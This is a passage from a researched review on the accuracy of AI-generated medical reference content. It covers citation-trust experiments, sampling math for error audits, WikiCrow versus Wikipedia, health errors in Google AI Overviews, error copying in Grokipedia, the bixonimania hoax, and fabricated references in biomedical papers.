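The lower row of the table is based on only 48 decisions. CORA made the errors itself rather than having them planted, and nobody assigned good or bad citations at random. A physician who already found an answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show whether the citations did more harm than good.

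Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, randomly varied the citations shown to 303 members of the public who asked a chatbot their own questions. The short answers came with no citations, one or five. Some participants got relevant links, found by a web search on the answer, and others got random links, taken from other people's questions. People trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though they trusted answers with relevant links most. They did not trust answers with five citations more than answers with one.

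Participants checked a citation for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, just under 10%. Checking meant moving the mouse over the citation number to display the web address, so they probably read the source even less often. The experiment doesn't show that citations make people check less, because participants who saw no citations had nothing to check. Participants who checked citations also trusted the answers less, but they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

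However, *PaperTrail* (2026) cites an earlier study in which giving readers sources they could verify made them less likely to rely on a model when it was wrong. The effort needed to check may partly explain why the findings differ, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

PubMed IDs that a model gives from memory mostly lead to unrelated papers, so confirming that a cited paper exists is not enough. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), only 15.3% of the 577 IDs from Claude Opus 4.6 led to clinically relevant papers.

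Exact quotes next to each claim, like those models had to supply in *Verifiable by Construction*, would save reviewers a lot of searching. But Chanda and colleagues' physicians had the highlighted text in front of them and still made mistakes. Reviewers might make fewer mistakes if they read the passage and wrote down what it establishes before looking at the page's sentence. This would be slower and would need to be tested in a separate trial.

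### How many claims to check

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies than writing their own. Careful review of AI-written summaries can also take more time than the drafts save, so someone building a reference with thousands of pages will be tempted to check only a random sample of claims.

Suppose reviewers check n claims and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

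(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n

The last column of the table applies this to a collection of 1,000 pages with 40 claims each.

| Claims checked, with no errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Errors this would mean in 40,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | About 1,200 |
| 300 | 1% | About 400 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 120 |

If reviewers find no errors in a sample of 100 claims, the summaries could still average more than one error per page. With no errors in 300 claims, the highest plausible error rate is 1%, and a single error raises it to about 1.6%.

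The formula assumes the claims are independent and reviewers notice every error, and both assumptions are too optimistic. Errors cluster on certain pages, so ten claims from one page are less informative than ten claims from different pages. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims from each page and ρ measures how similar claims on the same page are. With ten claims per page and a ρ of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, so a sample of 300 claims is equivalent to about 107 independent claims. Taking one claim from each of 300 pages avoids this reduction.

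Missed errors matter at least as much. If reviewers catch only a share d of the errors and find none in n claims, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/(n·d). The pharmacists caught 55% of errors without help. At that rate, finding no errors in 300 claims puts the upper limit at about 1.8%, and lowering it to 1% would take about 545 claims with no errors found. The experiment on patient messages implies a catch rate of about 30%, which raises the limit for 300 claims to 3.3%. A builder can estimate d by planting errors in the sample and counting how many the reviewers catch.

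### Rare errors in dosing

An overall error rate counts a misspelt gene name and a tenfold overdose as one error each. Some reviews also record severity. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors evaluated 356 of 7,545 AI-written notes and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause. But reviewers can only rate the errors in their sample.

If, for example, 2,000 of the 40,000 claims concern doses and 20 of these are wrong, the dangerous errors make up 0.05% of all claims. A random sample of 300 claims has only a 14% chance of including one or more of them, so reviewers who pass the collection will usually have seen none. A sample would need about 5,600 claims to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and most of the errors would probably still be online after that review.

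Checking all 2,000 dosing claims takes about a third of that work and covers all 20 errors. A reviewer who notices 55% of errors would find 11 of them. Two such reviewers working separately would find about 16, if their misses are independent. It also makes sense to check every claim about contraindications and interactions, and all advice on pregnancy. A random sample of the remaining claims is still worth checking, to estimate the general error rate and to catch dangerous claims that nobody classed as high-risk.

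People may not check doses even when a rule requires it. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a hospital simulation of giving a patient an opioid, with errors planted in the set-up. Only 55% of participants noticed that the drug had the wrong strength or form, and 48% carried out the dosage check, the most frequently completed item on the double-check list. A page builder can require the reviewer to enter the dose found in the source before the software accepts the page, which at least makes a skipped check visible.

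Neither a random sample nor a full check of dosing claims will find a missing warning, because both cover only sentences that are on the page. *For the record* makes a similar point about medical notes, where omissions are hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. For a drug page, the reviewer can go through the official label and look for each warning on the page. For metformin, the reviewer would check that the page includes the boxed warning on lactic acidosis and the eGFR limit of 30. Gene and cell type pages have no such label, so finding an omission there depends on what the reviewer already knows.

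## Machine-written gene articles compared with Wikipedia

Reference pages written by people also contain errors, so the error rate of a machine-written page means little unless it is compared with that of the page readers would otherwise use, which for genes is often Wikipedia. FutureHouse has compared its WikiCrow articles with Wikipedia's twice, and the second comparison is the most comprehensive yet for biomedical pages.

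### The 2023 drafts

Rodriques counted 19,255 human genes that code for proteins, and 3,639 of them had a Wikipedia article that was more than a stub. In 2023 WikiCrow drafted articles on the other 15,616. Fifty copies ran in parallel and finished in a few days, drawing on 871,000 papers. Rodriques estimates that a human expert would have needed about 60,000 hours, or nearly four hours per gene.

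FutureHouse then picked 100 statements at random and checked whether each had a relevant citation nearby and the cited literature contained the information. About 9% of the statements were incorrect by that test. With a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be between 4% and 16%.

In *PaperQA2*, the announcement of the next version, Rodriques acknowledges that the first machine-written articles were less accurate on average than the human-written ones already on Wikipedia. But the genes they covered had no proper Wikipedia article, so without the flawed drafts a biologist would have had to spend an afternoon reading the original papers.

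### The 2024 experiment

Skarlinski and colleagues rebuilt WikiCrow on PaperQA2, the search system described earlier. PaperQA2 writes four sections on each gene, covering its structure, function, interactions and clinical significance. GPT-4 Turbo adds an overview, and a script joins the pieces. On average, an article took about eight minutes, cost $4.48 and ran to 1,219 words, compared with 890 words for the Wikipedia article on the same gene.

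For this comparison, the researchers chose 240 genes that already had a proper Wikipedia article. They drew 500 statements from those articles and matched each with a statement from WikiCrow's article on the same gene. They removed the formatting, put all the references into one style and shuffled the statements. Four expert researchers graded the statements without knowing which source they came from, and completed 375 gradings. A statement could be several sentences long, and it failed if any one of them was unsupported.

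| | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 142 (83.0%) | 104 (61.5%) |
| Cited but unsupported | 23 (13.5%) | 42 (24.9%) |
| No citation | 6 (3.5%) | 23 (13.6%) |
| Total | 171 | 169 |

The counts in this table are reconstructed. Skarlinski and colleagues report percentages for the two kinds of failure and mention a total of 171 WikiCrow statements. If the remaining 204 gradings were all for Wikipedia, no whole number of statements would give the published 24.9%, because 50 would be 24.5% and 51 would be 25.0%. A total of 169 Wikipedia statements reproduces every published percentage and p-value, but leaves 35 gradings unexplained. Some may be statements that the graders marked as not applicable, for instance because the source was inaccessible. Others may be repeats, since 40 statements went to more than one grader.

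The difference in unsupported statements is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0075), but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 20 percentage points.

The researchers then sorted the failed statements by cause. In a reasoning error, the text contradicts its sources, goes beyond what they support, or has no basis in any of them. WikiCrow had 12 of these (7.0% of its statements) and Wikipedia had 26 (15.4%). In an attribution error, the information probably appears in another of the article's sources, or the citation is too broad, such as a link to a whole database. WikiCrow had 10 of these and Wikipedia had 16, a difference that could be due to chance. FutureHouse's own staff did this sorting, so it is weaker evidence than the outside experts' grading.

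While developing WikiCrow, the team often saw it confuse one gene with another, so they had the model note which gene each passage was about. Only two of the 171 statements still contained this error.

The graders disagreed on nine (22.5%) of the 40 statements that more than one of them judged. That is well above WikiCrow's 13.5% rate of unsupported statements, so a different panel might have found a noticeably higher or lower rate. The comparison with Wikipedia is more reliable, because the same graders judged both sources blind and any strictness or leniency should have affected both.

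WikiCrow's rate rose from 9% to 13.5%, and Wikipedia's rose too, but the two tests differed. The 2023 test used only single sentences with one source each, while the later statements could contain several sentences, any of which could fail. The rise therefore doesn't mean that WikiCrow got worse.

### What the rate means for one page

The table applies these rates to a page of 20 statements, assuming that errors are independent, as in the earlier example of a page with 40 claims. At an error rate of p, the chance of at least one error is then 1 − (1 − p)^20.

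| | Average per page | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| WikiCrow: cited but unsupported | 2.7 | 94% |
| Wikipedia: cited but unsupported | 5.0 | 99.7% |
| WikiCrow: reasoning errors only | 1.4 | 77% |
| Wikipedia: reasoning errors only | 3.1 | 96% |

The system that outperformed Wikipedia would still put an unsupported statement on nearly every page and a reasoning error on about three pages in four. The Wikipedia rows are slightly unfair to Wikipedia because its articles are shorter. If Wikipedia's statements are as long as WikiCrow's, a Wikipedia page has about 15 statements for every 20 on a WikiCrow page, and 3.6 of them would be unsupported instead of five.

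Errors probably cluster in these articles too, because PaperQA2 writes a whole section from one set of search results, and some genes have many clear papers while others have only a few that conflict.

If 3% of statements were unsupported on half the pages and 24% on the other half, the average would still be 13.5%, or 2.7 unsupported statements per page, but the share of pages with at least one would fall from 94% to 73%. The experiment can't show how strongly unsupported statements cluster, because it tested fewer than one WikiCrow statement per article on average. The average number per page is therefore safer to quote than the share of pages affected.

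### How far the word "superhuman" applies

The title of the 2024 paper claims "superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge". For articles, the evidence is that WikiCrow's statements match their citations more often than statements by Wikipedia's volunteers do. That is a real achievement for a machine, but Wikipedia was a low standard, since a quarter of its statements failed and about an eighth had no citation. No specialist wrote an article on any of the 240 genes for comparison.

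A smaller study, *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, did compare models with specialists. Ten specialists each wrote a cited summary of 200 to 300 words on one clinical question, and three models used PubMed abstracts to write summaries on the same questions. The specialists then scored one another's summaries and the models' out of ten, without knowing who had written each one.

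| Author | Correctness | Completeness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 9.14 | 8.86 | 8.14 |
| Claude Sonnet | 9.12 | 8.40 | 7.34 |
| GPT-4o | 8.16 | 8.26 | 6.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.56 | 7.86 | 6.12 |

None of the differences between the specialists and Sonnet is statistically significant, though the one for usefulness comes close (p = 0.057). The specialists preferred the human summary in 26 of 50 comparisons, each with four texts to choose from. The best of these models was therefore about as correct as the experts and perhaps somewhat less useful, and none of its scores looks superhuman. The blinding was also imperfect, since the specialists identified the human text 64% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. WikiCrow's graders saw isolated statements, which are probably harder to identify as human- or machine-written.

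The WikiCrow experiment also measured support and not truth, and some of Wikipedia's failures were probably true statements with the wrong paper beside them.

The evaluation also did not test for omissions, so WikiCrow could have missed a gene's best-known link to a disease without lowering its score. Its articles are longer than Wikipedia's, but a longer article does not necessarily include the important facts.

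The comparison could only include genes that already had decent Wikipedia articles, and these tend to be well studied. WikiCrow is most useful for the other 15,616 genes, where the literature is often thinner. Its error rate could be higher for those genes, but the 2024 experiment didn't measure it.

Tilman Bayer reviewed the experiment for Wikimedia's monthly research newsletter in *Article-writing AI is less "prone to reasoning errors (or hallucinations)"*. He calls the result "rather remarkable", partly because the graders applied a looser rule than Wikipedia's own. They could pass a statement that its source did not directly support if a biology undergraduate would know it. Wikipedia's articles should have passed easily, since its editors are meant to follow the stricter rule.

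Bayer also found that FutureHouse's website listed only 235 of the 240 articles, and that some of the genes they covered didn't seem to have an English Wikipedia article, although the study design required one. If a few pairs were faulty, the effect on the totals is probably small. Bayer credits the researchers with publishing their code, the articles and the graders' verdicts, so anyone can check the results. None of the researchers replied in the comments under the review.

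Skarlinski and colleagues limit the claim to systems that search the literature, and expect GPT-4 alone to hallucinate at high rates. Evidence from Wikipedia articles written with general AI tools fits that caution. Wiki Education, which helps university classes edit Wikipedia, examined articles that a detection program had flagged as AI-written. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that only 7% had invented sources, but more than two thirds failed verification because a real and relevant-looking source did not contain the information. That is a share of articles, so it can't be compared with WikiCrow's 13.5%, which is a share of statements. By the calculation above, most WikiCrow articles would also fail if one bad citation were enough to fail an article.

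### Whether the result carries over to drugs and diseases

Wikipedia is a much weaker standard for drugs than for genes. Gaps in drug articles are also more serious because they can lead to injury, whereas a gap in a gene article may delay a biologist's work. Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, used a database to pick three indications (conditions the drug treats) and three contraindications (conditions in which patients must not take it) for each of 574 drugs. They then searched for the names of those conditions in each drug's Wikipedia article and in 40 PubMed abstracts.

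| Text | Indications named | Contraindications named |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia article | 20.3% | 9.8% |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% |

All four figures are low because the matching was strict. "Diabetes" did not count as a match if the database had "type 1 diabetes". The same rule applied to both columns, so it doesn't explain why contraindications appeared only half as often. Official FDA labels, which exist for 472 of the drugs, mentioned the two about equally often.

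A machine-written drug page could therefore match Wikipedia and still omit most of the people who should avoid the drug. A page built from PubMed abstracts is likely to have the same gap. Rayeed and colleagues found it even though half of their abstracts came from a search specifically for harms and contraindications. The models they tested did not cause the gap, because they used passages that stated a contraindication just as effectively as passages that stated an indication.

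Older audits of Wikipedia's drug articles reached different conclusions. McGill University's *Can You Trust Dr. Wikipedia?* describes a study of 100 randomly chosen drugs that found excellent accuracy and good completeness. Nine years later, a study of 100 chemotherapy drugs rated nearly two thirds of the articles as poor, with basic facts such as contraindications missing. The choice of drugs probably explains much of the difference. A finding that machine-written articles are better than Wikipedia's could therefore mean more for some drugs than for others.

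Expert-written drug information is a harder test. In *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information*, Sametinger, Maas and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini about 20 oral cancer drugs. Four questions covered precautions, storage, side effects and interactions, roughly the content of a short patient page. The researchers compared the answers with fact sheets that a German university hospital uses in routine care.

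In answers from June 2024, accuracy averaged 92.7% for Copilot and 97.6% for Gemini, counting only statements with a counterpart on the fact sheet. But Copilot's answers covered only 60.2% of what the fact sheets contained, and Gemini's covered 69.3%. For both chatbots, the answers about precautions were the most accurate and the least complete. Those answers would have scored very well on a WikiCrow-style test, although they left out warnings that the hospital considers necessary.

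*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found the same pattern in Google's AI Overviews, which it scored against lists of what physicians thought a good answer should contain. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. Of the accuracy points they lost, 89% were for missing content and 11% for errors. How well an overview was grounded in its sources was unrelated to its score (a correlation of 0.01), and the 320 overviews without sources did about as well as the rest. Some omissions are unavoidable because an overview is much shorter than a reference page. The lack of correlation is a bigger concern for anyone who uses citation support to judge quality.

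*Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reverses the WikiCrow comparison by measuring how much of a good human article a machine reproduces. Research agents wrote about the subjects of 100 new Wikipedia articles that had passed the site's quality review. The subjects ranged well beyond medicine. The best agent covered 30.8% of the facts in the human articles. In an article on parasitic ants, the agents handled general definitions well but missed exact figures such as gene counts.

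The cited pages supported 67.6% of the statements written by the best system in the comparison. Yet a judging model preferred Gemini 3 Pro's articles to the human ones on 58% of the writing-quality criteria, so good prose appears to be a poor guide to how many facts an article contains. The exact figures are uncertain because Gemini models did all the judging and pages behind a paywall could count against a system. Systems also got no credit for correct facts that the Wikipedia article lacked.

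Other comparisons with expert texts add little. Jones, Olsen and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Six Large Language Models' Generative Ability*, scored AI texts on four topics in eye surgery and disease against published articles. The human texts scored 12 out of 12, and the best AI tool, OpenEvidence, scored 10.5. But two of the researchers had written the human texts, and the AI tools were free versions from 2025. Ranganatha, Ramanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of the Readability of Google Gemini-Generated Versus UpToDate Clinical Contents*, and Ding, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Readability Comparison of AI-Generated Versus UpToDate Educational Content on Stroke Management*, measured how easy the texts are to read, not whether they are accurate. *Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* compared the length, style and references of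 17,790 pairs of articles, but did not measure their accuracy either.

None of these studies repeats WikiCrow's blind test on drug or disease pages. A system that searches full papers and cites as it writes can probably match sentences to sources more reliably than volunteers on those pages too, since nothing about that skill seems specific to genes. But WikiCrow's result does not show that such a system would be better than the human alternative for drugs, which includes an official label that experts and regulators have checked for missing warnings. A fair test would grade a drug page's statements blind, as Skarlinski and colleagues did for gene articles, then compare the page with the label and count every missing contraindication as an error.

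## How errors reach the public and return to the literature

Once a page is online, its builder can correct the page but not the copies that other people make of it. Suppose a metformin page gives the maximum daily dose for children as 2,550 mg, when the label gives 2,000 mg. The error could travel in a loop:

1. Parents read the page, and some act on it.
2. Other websites copy the sentence, and chatbots repeat it.
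3. The author of a review article takes the figure from one of them and cites it.
4. Authors of other reviews, or of a clinical guideline, rely on that article.
5. A search program gathering evidence for a new metformin page finds the copies and the review, and the model writes the wrong dose again.

At the first step, the drug label doesn't support the false claim, so comparing the two would catch the error. By the last step, several real documents contain the claim, and an entailment check against any of them will pass it. The documents also look like independent confirmation, although they all derive from one page.

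Researchers and journalists have observed parts of this loop, mostly in separate cases.

| Link | Observed | Feared |
|---|---|---|
| Readers act on the error | Dangerous advice at the top of search results | Injuries among people who followed it |
| Sites and chatbots repeat it | Chatbots describing an invented disease as real, and citing an AI-written encyclopedia | Errors about real drugs and diseases spreading the same way |
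| Authors cite it | Journal papers citing the invented disease, and studies that don't exist | Authors taking such errors from topic summaries |
| Reviews and guidelines absorb it | Nonexistent studies in systematic reviews | Changed treatment recommendations |
| New pages repeat it | An AI-written encyclopedia citing chats with the model that writes it | One medical error going all the way round |

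### Google's health summaries

In early January 2026, the *Guardian* published an investigation of health advice in Google's AI Overviews. Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026), Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* and Search Engine Journal describe cases from the investigation.

| Subject | What the overview told people | What was wrong |
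|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | Avoid high-fat foods. | Standard advice is the opposite. Following the overview could leave a patient less able to tolerate chemotherapy or surgery. |
| Liver blood tests | A mass of numbers for the normal range. | The numbers took no account of sex, ethnicity or nationality. |
| Vaginal cancer | A pap test is a test for it. | Pap tests screen for cervical cancer. |

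The mental health charity Mind also objected to summaries on psychosis and eating disorders, some of which it thought could lead people to avoid seeking help.

Google removed some of the summaries. Its spokesperson told The Independent that the company doesn't comment on individual removals, and that its clinicians had found the information "not inaccurate" in many instances and supported by high-quality websites. The liver test summaries could have such support and still mislead readers, because an overview can copy a website's correct range for one group of patients without naming the group. A reader with liver disease who compares a result with the wrong range may be falsely reassured.

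At first, Google also removed the overviews only for certain search phrasings. According to Android Authority, the overview disappeared for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", but still appeared for "lft reference range". The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, had spotted the problem in early 2025, so people may have been seeing those numbers for most of a year before Google acted.

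Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reports an analysis in which about one claim in nine had no support in the cited sources. The analysis covered AI Overviews in general, so the rate for health searches could be higher or lower.

Little prompts readers to check a summary against its sources. According to a BMJ blog post, clicks through to the original websites fall by 40% to 60% when a search engine shows a summary. Google has said that its overviews tell people when to seek expert advice, but the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that this warning is missing when the health advice first appears. The warning comes below the overview, in smaller and lighter type, and Google did not deny this.

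Courts may push operators to respond faster by holding them liable for false answers. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) reported one such ruling in June.

### What is known about harm to patients

The experts who criticised the pancreatic cancer advice described what could happen to a patient who followed it. To show actual harm, someone would have to find patients who read the advice, changed their diet because of it, and did worse as a result.

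Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that harm from AI health advice is currently almost impossible to track. When advice from an AI system hurts someone, there is no record outside the company's platform, the user has no way to report it, and independent researchers cannot measure the consequences. If that is right, we can infer very little about the number of injuries from the lack of documented ones.

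Simple arithmetic shows how much is missing. If people view health summaries N times, a share e of those views contains a dangerous error, a share a of those readers act on it, and a share h of those who act come to harm, then:

injuries = N · e · a · h

If AI-written summaries receive ten million views, 1% of those views include a dangerous error, 10% of the readers who see an error act on it, and 1% of those who act are injured, then 100 people are hurt. If only 1% of the readers who see an error act on it, ten are hurt. Nearly all studies of AI health information measure something like the error rate, and they seldom separate dangerous errors from trivial ones. For example, a BMJ Future Health (2026) article describes a test of five popular chatbots in which half the answers were somewhat or highly problematic. The researchers chose subjects already prone to misinformation, so that rate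 is probably higher than it would be for ordinary topics. It also doesn't show how many readers act on errors or how many of those are injured.

The study of Kenyan clinics described earlier came closer, because 67 harmful recommendations ended up in patients' final notes. This is evidence about a among clinicians, but it doesn't establish what happened to the patients.

A full account would also subtract the harm people avoid. Menczer lists benefits such as plain-language explanations at any hour and help for people with language or literacy barriers. Some of those people would otherwise have read something worse or nothing at all.

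### Grokipedia and the copying of errors

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. The company's language model, Grok, writes and revises the articles and chooses their references. Readers can suggest corrections but cannot edit.

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected almost all of Grokipedia's roughly 885,000 articles within days of its launch and compared them with Wikipedia's. More than half carried a notice that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia, and many passages were identical. Some mistakes were copied too, such as the ungrammatical "Commissioned on 1996" in both sites' articles on an Indian power station. A wrong drug dose would be copied in the same way.

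Most biology articles were of the adapted kind. The other articles, which Grok had rewritten more freely, used worse sources. Among these, 11.7% cited at least one website that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.9% of Wikipedia's articles on the same subjects. Across the whole encyclopedia, the new sources included Natural News, a website known for conspiracy theories about vaccines.

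DiResta reports in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that Grokipedia left it unclear whether vaccines cause autism and drew on discredited researchers with retracted papers. Large studies have found no link between vaccines and autism. The essay is a commentary, not a systematic test, so it doesn't show how common such pages were.

Tuquero (2025), a reporter at the fact-checking site PolitiFact, examined the references in Grokipedia articles. The article "Monday" was a near copy of Wikipedia's but had lost all 22 references. An article on the singer Feist stated that her father had died in May 2021 and cited a magazine's 2017 list of indie songs. A 2017 list can't support a claim about 2021, so this is an example of the wrong-source error described in the first section. In Tuquero's sample, wording that differed from Wikipedia's tended to be unsupported, unreferenced or misleading. Readers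 also couldn't see what had changed after somebody suggested a correction.

The encyclopedia has changed since then. The latest version of *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) compares 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia counterparts as they stood in September 2026.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per 1,000 words, all subjects | 34.0 | 21.8 |
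| Academic share of citations, science and medicine | 35% | 25% |
| Company share of citations, science and medicine | 11% | 19% |

The last two rows are based on only 73 pairs of articles, and the group mixes medicine with subjects such as computing and space, where company sources are more natural. Mehdizadeh and colleagues sorted sources by type but did not test whether a source was good or whether it supported the sentence, so a page with fewer academic citations could still be correct.

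Triedman and Mantzarlis had found the opposite pattern at Grokipedia's launch, when 19 of its 100 most-cited websites were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's. The studies' methods may explain part of the difference. Triedman and Mantzarlis classified websites, so a scholarly book on Google Books did not count as academic, whereas Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the book itself. Neither study gives separate results for medical pages or measures the accuracy of the pages.

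Grokipedia, an encyclopedia built on the same family of models as the Grok chatbot, has cited the chatbot's statements as evidence. At launch, it contained 1,050 citations to Grok conversations that people had shared online. In one of them, a user asked Grok for dirt on a Belgian politician, and a claim from the reply went into the politician's article with the conversation as its source. These citations are a tiny share of the total, and the example is political, but the same steps would work for a claim about a drug.

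Other companies' chatbots now cite Grokipedia. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* gives figures from the marketing firm Ahrefs, which ran 13.6 million prompts through ChatGPT. More than 263,000 responses (about 2%) referred to Grokipedia, compared with 2.9 million (about 21%) for English Wikipedia. According to Dataconomy, ChatGPT avoided Grokipedia on HIV/AIDS, where Grokipedia's errors were well known, but used it on more obscure topics. Anthropic's Claude also cited Grokipedia. OpenAI said it aims to draw on a broad range of public sources and viewpoints.

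Avoiding Grokipedia on notorious topics is sensible, but it leaves the little-known ones, and most genes and rare diseases are little known.

### The invented disease

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team planted an error to see how far it would spread. In early 2024, they made up an eye and skin condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by screens. They published two blog posts about it and put two papers on a preprint server, which hosts studies before peer review.

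The hoax was deliberately easy to detect. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper stated outright that it was made up.

By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was calling the invented disease bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of the questions named the disease, which makes a model more likely to treat it as real. Others only described discoloured eyelids and blue light. Those results are more worrying because a real patient would ask that way.

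Futurism notes that the replies came within weeks of the papers. Training a new model usually takes longer than that, so the earliest answers more likely came from live search, though the experiment did not distinguish between training and search. If so, retrieval worked as designed, since the system found documents that matched the query and the model wrote sentences that those documents supported.

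Researchers then cited the fake preprints in peer-reviewed papers, almost certainly without reading them. The preprint server has since removed both preprints.

The test was harder than ordinary use in one respect, because nothing else had been written about bixonimania and every search for the name led to the hoax. A fake paper about metformin would compete with thousands of real ones. A new gene name or a very rare disease is closer to the test case, since only a handful of papers may exist. The test was also easier in one respect, because the hoax included an acknowledgement to the Starship Enterprise, an obvious clue that a serious fraud would leave out.

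### References to studies that don't exist

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led an audit of references to papers that, unlike those on bixonimania, do not exist. *The Lancet* published it as a research letter in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, the audit covered 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, all from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of full texts.

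For each reference with an identifier, a program fetched the record for that identifier and compared its title with the one cited in the paper. If the titles didn't match, and the mismatch remained after several filters, the program searched for the cited title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It classed titles it found in none of them as fabricated, and titles it found under another identifier as ordinary mistakes.

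One analysis found 4,046 fabricated references among the 97.1 million it could verify, or about one in 24,000. They appeared in 2,810 papers. Figures from CIDRAP and from Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) show that the problem is growing quickly.

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
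|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (end of the year) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

The twelvefold rise in the headlines refers to the last column. The share of papers affected rose about tenfold.

The counts could be too high or too low. The program's precision was 91%, so roughly one flagged reference in eleven may be genuine. A search can also miss a real paper. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, a study of chatbots in orthodontics, found that counting failed database lookups as missing papers raised one rate from 74% to 90%. But according to Practical Neurology, the audit did not estimate how many fakes it missed, and it left out references without a PubMed identifier. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so the excluded references may well contain a higher share of fakes.

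The audit also couldn't determine the cause of the rise, which began in mid-2024. That timing fits the spread of chatbots in 2023, since papers usually take 100 to 200 days to appear. But paper mills, which sell manuscripts to researchers, may also have been busier, and the archive's indexing may have changed.

Most of the affected papers (2,564) had only one or two fabricated references, and a paper can still be sound with a fabricated reference. At the other extreme, a paper on urinary surgery had 18 fake references among the 30 that the program checked. Each fake reference fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists.

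The rate of fabricated references was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, and guideline writers rely on reviews. The University of Eastern Finland reports in *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles* that other articles have already cited some of the fakes, and that some appear in systematic reviews that inform care. The researchers fear, but have not shown, that a fabricated study could lead a guideline to change patients' treatment. Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *Citation integrity in the AI era* that such references may distort recommendations on digestive and liver disease. Tuquero recalls that the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report of May 2025 also cited sources that did not exist. The Med-V1 audit found a different kind of error in guidelines, statements that contradict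 real studies.

Fabricated citations can indirectly affect even a page builder that copies its references from database records. The program can retrieve a review that cites a nonexistent study and repeat the review's claim with a genuine reference to the review.

Topaz and colleagues recommend four remedies:

- Journals should check references automatically before peer review.
- Indexing services should attach information on a paper's reference problems to its record.
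- Publishers should screen papers already in print, and correct or retract those whose conclusions depend on a fake.
- Research integrity databases should give fabricated references a category of their own.

The second would help retrieval systems most, because a program could read the warning before the paper reaches the model. At the time of the audit, publishers had done nothing about 98.4% of the affected papers.

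### Rules for machine-written text

The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that the preprint server arXiv threatens a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked model output, including invented references. This is the firmest penalty so far. Preprint servers matter because chatbots can repeat claims that haven't been peer reviewed, as they did with the bixonimania preprints.

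The wider response has been patchy, and much of the writing about journals consists of proposals. *Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction* suggests that authors submit a short note explaining how their sources support a few key claims. This would catch citations of real papers that don't support the claim, which an automatic search for titles cannot do. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* argues for treating invented citations as misconduct in papers where citations serve as data. Systematic reviews are an obvious candidate. In other papers, an invented reference would remain bad practice but not misconduct.

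Wikipedia's core content rules apply to both human-written and AI-written text. Readers must be able to trace information to a reliable published source, and editors may not add their own unpublished analysis. An AI-written gene article could in principle meet both rules, but someone has to open each source to check, and more than two thirds of the suspected AI articles that Wiki Education examined failed that check. A shared chatbot conversation, of the kind Grokipedia cites, would conflict with Wikipedia's guidance against user-generated sources.

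### Where no human-written page exists

Strict rules that keep out flawed pages can leave many topics with only a stub or no page, as was the case for most human genes when WikiCrow began. A flawed draft at least gives a biologist a list of papers to start from.

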